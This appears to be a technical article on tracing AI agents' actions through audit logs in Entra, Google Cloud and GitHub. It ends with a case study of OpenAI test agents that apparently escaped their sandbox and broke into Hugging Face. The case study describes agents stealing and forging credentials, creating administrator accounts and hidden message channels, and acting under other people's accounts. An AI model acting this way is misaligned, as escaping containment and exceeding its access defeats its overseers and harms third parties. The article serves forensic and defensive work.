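Suppose Dana's employer runs its agents under Entra Agent ID, and her reporting agent hands the email sign-up to a subagent. The agent's platform creates a temporary identity for the subagent. Microsoft describes this arrangement, in which the new identity inherits permissions from the blueprint and the platform deletes it when the session ends. The audit log might contain an entry like this one, with invented names and shortened IDs:

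```
activityDateTime      2026-03-02T09:08:15Z
activityDisplayName   Add service principal
initiatedBy
  app
    displayName         report-agents
    servicePrincipalId  7c1e...
    agentType           agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal
    blueprintId         b410...
targetResources
  displayName         signup-helper-4471
  id                  e93a...
  agentType           agenticAppInstance
  blueprintId         b410...
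```

The entry is good evidence that software acting for the `report-agents` blueprint created an agent identity at 09:08, but it doesn't show that the reporting agent requested it. According to Microsoft, the only operation a blueprint can perform in Entra is creating and deleting agent identities. If twenty agents under this blueprint had each requested a helper, all twenty entries would have the same initiator. Here the platform has put the run number in the helper's display name, which identifies the agent instance, but the display name is free text that someone can change later.

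If the reporting agent had permission to create a group and did so with its own token, the entry's `initiatedBy` would probably contain the agent's ID and the value `agenticAppInstance`.

Dana doesn't appear in the entry for the helper either, because the platform made the request without a signed-in user. But such requests must specify a sponsor, so the platform could name Dana as the sponsor of every helper that works on her tasks, which would connect each helper to its principal. If the platform always names the head of sales instead, the sponsor field shows who is accountable for the helper but not whose task it was doing.

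An `agentType` value also doesn't prove that an agent chose to take the logged action. An intruder who stole a blueprint's secret could obtain tokens for any of its agents, and the log would attribute the intruder's actions to those agents. Microsoft's planning guide gives this as the reason to use separate blueprints for agents that don't share the same security risks. Foundry reduces the danger by letting Azure manage the credentials, so the blueprint has no secret to steal.

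### Google Cloud's agent identities

Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the resource that hosts it. Each agent deployed with this feature gets an identifier based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The identifier includes the company's organization number, the project, the region and the ID of the hosting resource. The agent also gets a certificate that lasts 24 hours, which Google renews automatically.

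By default, the agent's tokens for Google services work only together with this certificate, so someone who steals a token cannot use it elsewhere. Nobody can impersonate the agent identity or create a long-lived key for it. A log entry with this identity is therefore stronger evidence that the call came from the agent's own environment than an entry with a service account shared by several programs. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the logs show both the agent and the user when the agent acts for a user, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority.

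These protections cover only the agent's own identity. An agent with enough permissions could still create a service account and a key for it, as Dana's agent did with its cloud user on AWS. The investigator then needs the fields that Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* documents:

| What happened | Caller in the log | Additional field |
|---|---|---|
| A person or program used temporary credentials to act as a service account | The service account | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, with the identity behind it |
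| A program used a long-lived key | The service account | `serviceAccountKeyName`, with the key's ID |
| A Google service carried out a job that someone had set up | The service's own identity | `serviceDelegationHistory`, with the job's creator and ID (some services only) |

The first row describes impersonation, which is similar to assuming a role on AWS, except that the log can include the original caller even without a source identity. In Google's sample, the entry for creating a message topic names both the service account and the user impersonating it, so the investigator doesn't need to find the earlier entry for issuing the credentials. That entry may be missing, because Google logs it only if the customer has turned on Data Access logs for the identity service.

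Much as on AWS, the use of a long-lived key can't be traced directly to an agent, so the investigator has to look for the event that created the key. If an agent requested the key under its own identity, that event should be traceable to the agent's deployment.

Not all agents on Google Cloud have agent identities. Without one, an agent in Google's Agent Runtime runs under a service account or a Google-managed account called a service agent. VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions* reports that the security group Unit 42 extracted the credentials of such a default account, shared by agents in a project, and could use them to read the customer's storage.

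### What is available

Microsoft and Google released their core systems for general use in April 2026, but some of the features that keep records accurate are newer or still in preview. The Google dates below come from Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*, and the Microsoft date comes from a release note copied in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026).

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Generally available since April 2026 |
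| Creating agent identities with the wizard in Entra's admin center | Preview |
| Entra policies for inactive agents and missing sponsors | Preview |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | Generally available since 22 April 2026 |
| Google's vault for agents' outside credentials (auth manager) | Generally available since 22 August 2026 |
| Google's temporary access grants for agents | Preview |

Older agents may still lack this kind of identity. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, customers could start moving agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool, to Entra Agent ID in August 2026. Microsoft began moving agents automatically in September. Logs of what a Copilot Studio agent created in spring 2026 may therefore show the agent's old identity.

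### Software, deployments and running copies

In its planning guide, Microsoft recommends one identity for each "logical agent", such as the inventory agent or the product-comparison agent, and says that extra copies of the same code don't need separate ones. Under this advice, forty copies of Dana's reporting agent would all appear in the log under one ID. Two other Microsoft guides could easily be read as giving every running copy its own identity. The guide to agent logs defines an agent identity as "a specific running instance of an agent", and the best-practice guide recommends a unique identity for each agent instance.

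In Foundry, all unpublished agents in a project share one Entra agent identity. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity. If three developers are each testing a different unpublished agent in the same project and one of the agents creates an unwanted group, the identity in the log shows only which project the agent belongs to.

Google assigns an identifier to each deployment of an agent. If a company deletes an agent and redeploys the same code under the same name, the new agent gets a new identifier, but updating the code on the existing resource leaves the identifier unchanged. Two log entries with the same identifier can therefore come from different versions of the software. The identifier also doesn't distinguish one run or conversation from another.

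Microsoft argues that giving each copy its own identity would clutter the directory without improving audits or accountability. This is reasonable when the copies are interchangeable and an investigator only needs to know which software to fix. But if a malicious web page tricked one of the forty copies into creating a user account, the investigator would also need to know which copy it was, what it had read and whose task it was doing, and a separate identity would help with this.

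Temporary identities can provide that separation, but creating one takes an unpredictable amount of time. Requests in quick succession sometimes fail because Entra cannot yet find the object it has just created. Hosting platforms from other companies can have at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when they work without a signed-in user. A platform that created 40 a day would reach this limit on the seventh day unless it deleted them as tasks ended. For large volumes, Microsoft recommends a shared identity, with session IDs in the application's own records.

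That leaves the operator to link each credential to an agent instance. One way would be to save an identifier for every token that a run receives. Microsoft's published sample agent token includes one, called `uti`. The operator could then look for the same value in Entra's sign-in log, provided that copies of the agent don't share tokens.

### When a sponsor leaves

A sponsor who resigns isn't automatically removed from the agent's record. Rencore's governance software has a field that counts how many of an agent's sponsors have disabled Entra accounts. In such cases, the agent still formally has a sponsor, but nobody who can answer questions about it.

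Microsoft offers one automated workflow template that notifies the sponsor's manager and co-sponsors, and another that transfers sponsorship when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves. A company can also choose a group as sponsor, so that one departure doesn't leave the agent without anyone responsible for it. These measures keep someone currently responsible for the agent, but an investigator still has to check older log entries to find out who the sponsor was, or who belonged to the sponsoring group, when the agent created something.

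Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on, according to Semperis, a directory security company. Sponsors can also help judge whether the agent's behavior was expected, because they know what it was for.

Microsoft is also testing a default policy for unused agents. Entra notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables its identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. If Dana's agent ran only on 2 March 2026, Entra would disable its identity at the end of May and delete it a year later. Any long-lived key the agent had created elsewhere could still work.

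When an Entra administrator deletes an agent identity, the agent's user account stays in the tenant but can no longer sign in, according to Microsoft's FAQ. Google similarly keeps the permissions a customer granted to a deleted agent until someone removes them manually.

### When an agent uses a person's login

Neither Entra nor Google Cloud can mark an agent that works under an employee's account, because there is no agent identity to record in the log. Entra also cannot mark an agent that a developer registers as an ordinary application, even if the developer calls that application an "agent identity".

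*New Graph API methods available for Entra ID audit logs operations*, on michev.info, shows a sign-in record with the value `notAgentic`. This value means only that the identity isn't registered as an agent's. It doesn't establish whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent was using that identity. An investigator who filters the log for agents would therefore miss every agent that signed in with a person's or an ordinary program's login.

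Microsoft advises companies not to give agents ordinary user accounts, mainly because agents cannot complete multifactor authentication, they clutter the staff address list, and reviews designed for employees may wrongly remove their access. The advice helps with agents that the IT department sets up. But introducing a new identity type does not discourage employees from lending agents their own logins, so companies also have to discourage this in other ways.

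### What other organizations see

An Entra agent identity can obtain tokens only in the tenant where it was created. A software vendor can publish a blueprint to its customers, but each customer's tenant has its own agent identities. If the vendor's agent misbehaves at two customers, the agent ID in one customer's logs will differ from the ID in the other's. The two identities share a blueprint, which identifies the vendor's product.

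A service that accepts tokens from the company's tenant learns somewhat more, because a token can identify the agent, the subject and the parent blueprint as well as the tenant. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for Semperis, decoded one of the intermediate tokens that an agent needs to use its user account, and found the agent identity's ID in all three fields that identify the requesting program and the subject. These IDs are long strings of letters and digits, and Microsoft's sample token doesn't include the sponsor's name or anything that distinguishes one running copy from another. To find out more, the service would have to give the ID to the company and ask.

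An identifier from one cloud can also appear in another cloud's logs. Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud incidents, shows that when a program with an Azure identity exchanges its token for a Google Cloud one, Google's log records the Azure object ID. The Google customer can then ask the Azure customer about that exact ID.

Most outside services accept neither kind of identity. Entra agents cannot use Entra's single sign-on to open web applications, so the email service that Dana's agent signed up for would receive only an email address and a password or key. Google's auth manager stores API keys and OAuth tokens for such services and records which agent retrieved them, but the outside service receives the key or token without the agent's Google identity. If the agent opens a new account and keeps the key in a script, the auth manager has no record of it. For an agent working in a user's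 code repositories, the auth manager can supply an OAuth token that the user has approved, and only the company's own records connect that token to the agent's Google identity.

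## GitHub as an outside service with its own records

Dana's agent also created a deploy key on GitHub, where her employer keeps its code. GitHub has its own accounts, credentials and audit log, so the agent's AWS role and run number don't appear there unless somebody adds them. To trace the key to Dana's request, an investigator has to match entries in GitHub's log with her employer's records.

### The deploy key

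GitHub attaches the public half of a deploy key to a single repository, and the script's server uses the private half to prove that it may fetch the code. The key has no expiry date and belongs to the repository, not to a person. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, it therefore keeps working after its creator loses access to the repository. If Dana left the company in May, the script could still fetch its code every Monday.

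GitHub calls the creation event `public_key.create`. With invented values and most fields omitted, the entry might look like this:

```
created_at                2026-03-02T09:07:21.418Z
action                    public_key.create
actor                     dana-sales
repo                      example-co/weekly-report
programmatic_access_type  Fine-grained personal access token
hashed_token              h7Qx...
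user_agent                python-requests/2.32
title                     weekly report script
fingerprint               SHA256:4vKe...
read_only                 true
```

The actor is Dana because the agent used her token. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists no field for an agent or agent session in this event. The title is free text, so Dana's employer could have its agents include the run number there, though nothing would stop an agent from entering the wrong one.

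The fingerprint is a short code computed from the key. An investigator who finds the private key on the script's server can compute the same code and look for it in the log. GitHub's log page has no free-text search, so she would filter for `public_key.create`, export the results and search the file.

She would have to do this soon. GitHub keeps most events for 180 days, according to its *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, so the March entry is still available on 3 August but expires at the end of the month. The audit log page shows only the past three months unless she enters an earlier date, so she could wrongly conclude that the entry is gone. GitHub keeps Git events, such as fetching or uploading code, for only seven days. She can therefore find out when the agent created the key, but can see only the script's last fetch or two.

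A deploy key complicates tracing less than the AWS access key does, because it works for only one repository and is read-only by default. The script cannot use it to create cloud users or more keys. According to GitHub's *Restricting deploy keys in your organization*, new organizations (GitHub's term for a company's shared account) also have deploy keys turned off by default. Dana's employer must have allowed them or set up its organization before this became the default.

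### Whom GitHub lists for each credential

An agent can use several kinds of credential on GitHub. One is the personal access token, a secret that a person generates in her own account and gives to a program. An older "classic" token grants broad types of access to the repositories its owner can reach, while a fine-grained token grants only chosen permissions on chosen repositories.

A company can also register a GitHub App, which is a program with its own identity on GitHub, and install it on some or all of its repositories. The app can request an installation token to act as itself, or a user token to act for someone who has authorized it.

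| Credential | How long it works | Whom or what the log identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Until it expires or someone revokes it | The person who created it |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Until it expires or someone revokes it | The person who created it |
| App installation token | One hour | The app |
| App's user token | Usually a few hours, and the app can renew it | The user, with an access type that points to an app |
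| Personal SSH key, for fetching and uploading code | Until someone removes it | The owner of the account |
| Deploy key | Until someone removes it | The key, by its hash, but not whoever used it |

Some companies instead give their software a machine user, which is an ordinary GitHub account that no human uses. A person has to set it up because GitHub's terms forbid bots from registering accounts. The log lists the machine user by name but doesn't distinguish between agents that share it.

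### Alice's token

In Dana's case, the log at least records the right person, because the agent was working for the token's owner. When colleagues share an agent, it often doesn't. Mandal's *The Attribution Graph Is Only as Good as Its Evidence* gives an example in which an agent uses the token of an employee, Alice, to propose deleting a file while she is asleep. Mandal writes for Aurva, which sells software for this problem, but GitHub's documentation supports the main point.

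Suppose Alice creates a classic token in January and puts it in the settings of an agent that her whole team uses. In June, Bob messages the agent to ask for a new server, and the agent adds a deploy key to the company's website repository while setting it up. GitHub lists Alice as the actor because the request arrived with her token. GitHub never received Bob's message, which went to the agent's platform.

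The entry correctly identifies the token's owner, but it can easily be mistaken for a record of what Alice did. The `user` field is also easy to misread. In ordinary entries, it identifies the user an action affected, not the one who asked for it, who in this case is Bob.

Mistaking Alice for the culprit also leads to a poor response. Suspending her account might stop the agent, but it would also stop her work. Revoking the token is more precise, but it would break every other program that uses it. Neither step would remove the deploy key.

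### What else the log contains

For actions outside its website, GitHub also records an access type, which shows whether the caller used a personal token, an app or another credential. This distinguishes Alice's clicks on the website from requests made with her token, although a script Alice wrote could also have made those requests. If an agent controls a browser in which Alice is signed in, there is no token to record.

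The most useful field is `hashed_token`. GitHub computes it from the token with SHA-256, which always gives the same output for the same input but cannot practically be reversed. An investigator can hash the token from the shared agent's settings and search for every event with that value, as GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains. The page's Linux command produces base64, the format in GitHub's example search, but its Windows script produces hexadecimal, so she should check the format. If no one used the token anywhere else, the search would show everything the agent did with it. But if Alice pasted the same token into three agents, the results would cover all three.

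The `user_agent` field contains the name a client program reports for itself. It can distinguish two agents built with different software, but many programs use the same libraries and so may report the same name.

GitHub hides network addresses in the audit log until an organization's owner enables them, after which they appear for old entries as well as new ones. According to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your organization*, they appear only when the actor is a member or owner of the organization, and not for actions on public repositories. An address can distinguish Alice's laptop at home from the company's agent platform, but not two agents on that platform if their traffic leaves through the same address.

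### Joining GitHub's log to the operator's records

To get from Alice's name to Bob's, the investigator needs the agent platform's records. She could proceed as follows:

1. Find the creation event on GitHub and copy its time, token hash, repository and key fingerprint.
2. List the agents that had the token, by hashing the tokens in their settings.
3. Find the runs of those agents that were active at the time, allowing for any difference between the two clocks.
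4. Read what those runs did, and look for the command that created the key.
5. Read who requested the run.

The third step is the most likely to leave more than one candidate. Suppose two agents share Alice's token and both work on the website repository at five past two:

| Time | Whose log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10 to 14:05:15 | Employer's | Run 812, for Bob, executes a script |
| 14:05:11 to 14:05:16 | Employer's | Run 977, for Carla, executes a script |
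| 14:05:12.310 | GitHub's | `public_key.create`, actor `alice`, fingerprint ending in 7Qd |
| 14:05:14.085 | GitHub's | `public_key.create`, actor `alice`, fingerprint ending in m2X |

Both GitHub entries have the same token hash, client software and network address. Either run could have created either key, which gives four possibilities. The investigator might guess that each run created one key, but she still wouldn't know which run created which key. GitHub records times to the millisecond, but even perfectly matched clocks wouldn't help, because both scripts were running when each key appeared.

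If the employer saved the scripts' output, the fingerprint ending in 7Qd may appear in run 812's output, which could settle the question. GitHub's programming interface (API) also returns an identifier with each response, and the audit log has a `request_id` field. An operator can make a test request to check whether the two match. If they do, saving this identifier for every request would let an investigator join the logs without comparing times.

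Large customers can also get a record of individual API requests, which can include the address requested, the content sent and the result. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* states that the customer must enable these records and can receive them only by streaming, in which GitHub continuously copies log entries to the customer's own system. GitHub leaves out requests to public repositories, according to its *Audit log*. These records would give the investigator more detail about each key, but if run 812 and run 977 sent similar requests, she would still need the employer's records to tell the runs apart.

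### GitHub's own coding agent

GitHub records much more when its own agent does the work. Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant, and its coding agent works on tasks in the background on GitHub's servers. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `actor_is_agent` | `true` when an AI agent carried out the action |
| `agent_session_id` | The agent session that produced the event, if there was one |
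| `user` | The person who started it |

If Bob had given his task to this agent, an entry for one of its actions should show that an agent acted, which session it acted in, and that Bob started that session. This is better than the AWS and Entra records in the earlier examples, which identified the agent instance only because the company had put a run number in a name. The `user` field means something different in these entries than in ordinary ones, so an investigator should check `actor_is_agent` first.

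When the agent commits (saves) a change to a repository, the commit lists Copilot as its author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the agent has also added an `Agent-Logs-Url` line to each commit message, with a permanent link to the session's logs (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The link stays in the repository's history after the audit entries expire. Anyone can type such a line into a commit message, so the investigator should open the link and check that the session contains the change.

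A commit's author name and its signature are separate kinds of evidence. Git, the software underneath GitHub, accepts whatever author name the client supplies. A cryptographic signature shows which key signed the commit. If an agent runs on Alice's laptop with her Git settings and automatic signing turned on, the commit can list Alice as its author and have her valid signature even though she never saw the code. Copilot's coding agent runs on GitHub's servers without Alice's private key, so a signature on one of its commits isn't hers. GitHub also uses its own key to sign changes that people make on its website. This signature confirms where the change was made but not who thought of it.

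Companies can also run some third-party coding agents through GitHub. GitHub's *Monitor agentic activity* describes a list of sessions from the past 24 hours, which administrators can filter by agent, including third-party agents, and by the user who started each session. For older activity, GitHub directs administrators to the audit log and the search `actor:Copilot`. A company that uses third-party agents should run a test session to see which actor name the log uses for those agents. An agent that runs outside GitHub and connects with Alice's personal token won't appear in the list because it has no GitHub session.

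The audit log covers what agents do on GitHub's website but not what people type to Copilot on their own computers. GitHub suggests that companies send those prompts to their own logging service. In July 2026, it also began testing a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot in several code editors (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). The stream is available only to enterprises that give staff company-managed GitHub accounts or store their data in a chosen region. Each record includes a user ID and a time, and GitHub cuts off long texts to keep the record under 1 MB. The documented fields don't include `agent_session_id`, so matching a prompt to an audit entry may again require comparing the user, time and content.

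### Who can read which records

Dana's employer can use GitHub's log only on GitHub's terms. They depend on the employer's subscription, on what its owners switched on beforehand, and on which account the agent used:

| Record | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Organization's audit log | The organization's owners |
| The same log through an API | Organizations on Enterprise Cloud, GitHub's plan for large customers |
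| Individual API requests | Enterprises that enabled and streamed them |
| Copilot prompts and responses | Eligible enterprises that enabled them |
| A user's personal security log | That user |
| Network addresses that the audit log doesn't display | GitHub |

The personal security log matters if an agent acts outside the company's organization. If Alice's token allowed it, the agent could create a repository in her personal account, and the company would have to ask Alice for the records. When employees use their own accounts for work, some events and network addresses also don't appear in the company's log, according to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*. If the agent used an account nobody at the company knew about, the company would have to ask GitHub for the records, and GitHub might require a court order.

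An export may be incomplete even for an owner with full access. GitHub limits exports to 100 MB of compressed data and ten minutes of processing. Exported Git events also exclude those started in a browser or through the API, so when an agent merges a change through the API, the resulting push to the main branch is missing. The investigator can look for the merge among the other events.

How long GitHub's audit logs are kept depends on the product as well as the type of event. Customers who run GitHub's software on their own servers keep the logs indefinitely unless they choose a shorter period, according to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*. For the version that GitHub hosts, GitHub's guide to reviewing an organization's audit log gives both the 180 days and "up to seven months", and 90 to 120 days for one of the APIs. A company that expects to investigate older events should save its own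 copy of the log.

Most other outside services will raise the same practical problems, though the details will differ. Each service has its own account names, so the company needs a list that connects `dana-sales` to Dana. GitHub can include an employee's company sign-in identity in the log, but a smaller service may have only an email address. Each service also has its own clock, and an investigator may search the wrong hour if one log uses universal time and another uses local time without specifying the zone. *Remove Deploy Keys*, an issue on GitLab's public tracker, criticizes deploy keys for having no user, never expiring and staying in place after a user leaves.

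GitHub is probably one of the easier services to investigate, because it sells to companies with security teams and publishes long lists of the events it records. The email service where Dana's agent opened an account may offer only a list of recent sign-ins, and someone at the company would have to recover the account's password to read it.

### Giving each agent its own app

GitHub recommends that companies wanting finer control use an app instead of a deploy key, and Mandal recommends that agents use an app instead of a personal token. If the shared agent had its own app, the log would list the app rather than Alice, and the company could suspend the agent without affecting her. The app's installation tokens expire after an hour and can be restricted to certain repositories and permissions.

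An app alone doesn't distinguish between copies of an agent. GitHub allows each app only one installation per organization, so forty copies of Dana's reporting agent would share an identity unless the company registered more apps. The operator can solve this by requesting a separate token for each run:

1. When run 4471 starts, the agent platform requests a new installation token from GitHub.
2. The platform computes the token's hash and stores it with the run number and Dana's name.
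3. The agent uses the token, and GitHub includes its hash in the log.
4. Months later, the investigator copies the hash from GitHub's log and looks it up in the platform's records.

With this method, the two deploy keys from five past two would be logged with different token hashes, one for Bob's run and one for Carla's. The platform needs to keep only the hash, not the token itself. A run longer than an hour needs several tokens, and the platform has to record the hash of each. If the agent gives its token to a subagent, GitHub's log won't distinguish between the two, so the subagent should get its own.

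GitHub's log still doesn't identify the principal, Bob, because an installation token represents the app. With a user token, the log would list Bob instead, but he would first have to authorize the app, and an investigator would have to use the access type to tell the agent's actions from Bob's.

Apps also have a long-lived secret, the private key they use to request tokens. Anyone who steals that key can request tokens too. If Dana's agent copied the key into the script so that the script could fetch code every Monday, the company would have replaced a key for one repository with a key for every repository the app can reach. The private key should stay on the agent platform, which could give the script a new read-only token each week.

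Switching to apps may also remove some evidence, because GitHub displays network addresses when the actor is a member or owner of the organization, and an app is neither. Elsewhere, though, the documentation says apps' addresses can appear too, so a company should test whether they do before relying on addresses to detect a stolen token.

None of this stops Alice from creating another personal token and pasting it into an agent. An organization can require an owner's approval before a fine-grained token works on its repositories, and the owner can ask what the token is for. The company should also deny its agents permission to add deploy keys, unless a task needs one.

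Many services have no equivalent of a GitHub App and offer only an account with one or more API keys. The company can still create a separate key for each agent and record which agent has it. At the email service, though, the agent opened the account itself, so the company can do this only if the agent reported the account before shutting down.

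## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, investigated from two sides

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym got out of the company's isolated research environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. For about a week that month, Hugging Face had logs of the intruder's actions but could not tell who was behind them, while OpenAI had detailed records of its agents but did not realize that they had broken into Hugging Face.

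Attribution in a case like this has three levels: the company that ran the agents, the model that drove them, and the agent instance that took a particular step. Hugging Face needed to identify the company to be sure the intrusion was over. OpenAI needed to identify the model to decide what to withdraw, and the instances because any of them might have left behind an account or credential that still worked.

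### What each company knew

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder was an autonomous agent system working from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The company thought the system was built on a security-research tool. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one anyone could download.

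The other side of the story comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. It shows how little the two companies' first contact had to do with attribution:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Announces that an agent system broke in, model unknown | Does not suspect its own agents |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
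| 19 July | | Gets an alert about unusual activity in its research systems and traces it to a test run, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials, and reports two more matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face |

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, but the technical report is the more direct source.

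OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and later let three outside researchers examine its records. They came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, focuses on 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to these tests before. On 27 June its responders linked unusual network traffic to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal server, responders found an unauthorized user account and unauthorized repositories on it. They revoked the agents' credentials and took the server offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI was evidently able to trace activity inside its own network to agents, but it had no particular reason to search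 for a victim outside until Hugging Face published its disclosure.

### The three matches

Two unrelated intrusions can leave similar traces by coincidence. One outside attacker could also have broken into both companies, leaving matching traces without any OpenAI agent being involved. An investigator has to weigh each match against both possibilities.

#### The credentials

OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials in an account at a third company, which runs a platform for storing software files. OpenAI calls this company Organization 1. The account belonged to a user of the platform whose credential had become public earlier. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used the account to store tools, results and more credentials.

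When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking those two. That is much better evidence than the replacements alone, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution.

The strength of this evidence depends on where the two matching credentials came from. The agents stole some credentials from inside Hugging Face and found others on the open internet, including 14 user credentials in a public dataset. An unrelated thief could easily have collected the public ones. If the two matching credentials came from inside Hugging Face, whoever filled the Organization 1 account had either carried out the intrusion or obtained credentials stolen in it. In describing the match, OpenAI does not specify which kind they were, and it concludes only that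 the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

#### The hostname

Hugging Face had also come across the hostname, or network name, of an OpenAI server. The server ran Artifactory, a program for distributing software packages, and OpenAI used it to supply test agents with packages without giving them open internet access.

This is the only match that points to OpenAI without the others. A package server for isolated tests had little reason to appear in an investigation of a break-in, although a customer's hostname can appear in a service's logs for innocent reasons. An outside attacker could also have taken over the server and sent traffic through it, or planted its name to mislead investigators. The hostname was therefore good evidence that the intrusion was somehow connected to OpenAI's research systems, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

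#### The Organization 1 account

Hugging Face had found the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation, apparently by a separate route. This is probably the strongest evidence that the two companies were investigating a single incident, because finding the same customer's account is less likely to be a coincidence than finding traces of the same popular hosting service. But the account is almost no help in identifying who was using it, because anyone who had seen the exposed credential could have logged in.

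Together, the matches make coincidence very unlikely, but they do not rule out an outside attacker who had entered both companies. OpenAI needed its own records to rule that out. The alert on 19 July had led responders to an ExploitGym run, and their analysis of an earlier run showed that agents had used the Organization 1 account in an attack on Artifactory. The matches then connected those agents to Hugging Face.

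OpenAI and Hugging Face had to link their records using traces the agents happened to leave behind. Unlike AWS's shared event ID, none of these traces was designed for joining records. If the agents had used a separate storage account for each target and deleted their files, the link might have rested on the hostname alone. Neither company could search the other's records, so they also had to talk to each other to make the comparison. If Hugging Face had already noticed the hostname by 16 July, it had a lead to OpenAI four days before the two companies compared evidence.

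### What the agents created

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts, terminated six pods (units of one or more programs run by Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines) and disabled 311 repositories. All of these were in OpenAI's own systems, where the agents also exchanged messages to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the accounts and pods as "model-created" but says only that agents used the repositories to exchange messages, so some of the 311 may have existed before the agents used them.

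The agents had been creating lasting resources for weeks, both at OpenAI and elsewhere. The last column of this table is an inference from how such services usually keep logs:

| What the agents created | Where | Identity the log would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting user account, 26 June | OpenAI's Artifactory server | The administrator identity in the agent's token |
| 22 administrator accounts | OpenAI, probably also Artifactory | An administrator identity, possibly another of the 22 |
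| Repositories used for messages | OpenAI's Artifactory server | The agents' shared credential, or an administrator |
| Six pods | OpenAI's computing clusters | The cluster identity whose credentials the agent had |
| Load balancers, 19 July | OpenAI's public cloud account | The cloud identity behind a stolen token |
| Repositories and datasets, May and July | Hugging Face | The user whose token was exposed |
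| Two pods, 12 July | Clusters connected to Hugging Face's | One of Hugging Face's own service identities |
| A new label on a stored software image | Organization 1 | The user whose credential was exposed |

Load balancers distribute incoming traffic among servers. These load balancers were open to the internet and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, so finding them mattered for safety as well as for documenting what happened.

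The administrator accounts may be the hardest to trace. Tracing a credential back to the event that issued it, as with an AWS key, would not work here because the agents had stolen the key Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens. They could therefore produce valid administrator tokens themselves, and a forged token has no issuing event. If an agent used a forged token to create one account and then used that account to create others, an investigator could trace the later accounts back to the first, but no further than the forged token.

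On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the stolen signing key in a readable part of the server's storage, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to regain administrator access. These agents could appear in the log under the same administrator identity as the earlier ones, although the instance, the test run and the model had all changed. Because the key still worked, removing the 22 accounts was not enough to revoke the agents' access. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment.

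#### Resources under other people's names

On Hugging Face, an investigator who followed the creation events would reach people who had no connection with the agents. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI experiment found six exposed user tokens and used them in requests to create a repository, and one agent then used one of the tokens to set up a small web application. In July, an agent used exposed credentials to create another repository. Unlike Alice, who had put her GitHub token in an agent's settings, the owners of these tokens had only let them become public. Neither they nor their employers would have any record of the agents, so they could tell the investigator only that someone else had used the token.

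The agents sent many requests through other companies' services, so the network address on a request would often have belonged to an intermediary. Without an intermediary, the address might have shown that the request did not come from the token's owner.

The agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts on 10 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any attempt succeed. A successful sign-up would have left Hugging Face a record to examine, probably with an invented name. Instead, the agents used existing accounts with real owners, whom an investigator could mistake for the culprits.

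OpenAI gave a wider count in July, saying that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). They used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks and another to store data, and they only read information from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly. That notice might be a service's first sign that an agent had used one of its customers' accounts.

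### One credential, more than a thousand agents

Even inside OpenAI, a creation event could seldom be traced to a single agent. OpenAI had given the agents a shared Artifactory credential for downloading packages. In May, agents discovered that they could also use it to leave notes for one another on the server. OpenAI wiped the server on 6 July after the outage and stopped giving the shared credential to new research runs, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. They created directories in the server's cache and put the text in the directory names.

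Agents could create directories with just the permissions they needed to install packages, and the server did not separate one user's activity from another's. A log of new directories could therefore show when each message appeared but not which agent wrote it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so there were many candidates.

Wijk and colleagues filled this gap with transcripts. A transcript is the operator's record of one agent run, with the agent's reasoning, the commands it issued and the results it received. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked with two sets of data:

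- a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of runs that had used the board or showed signs of the intrusion

They found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

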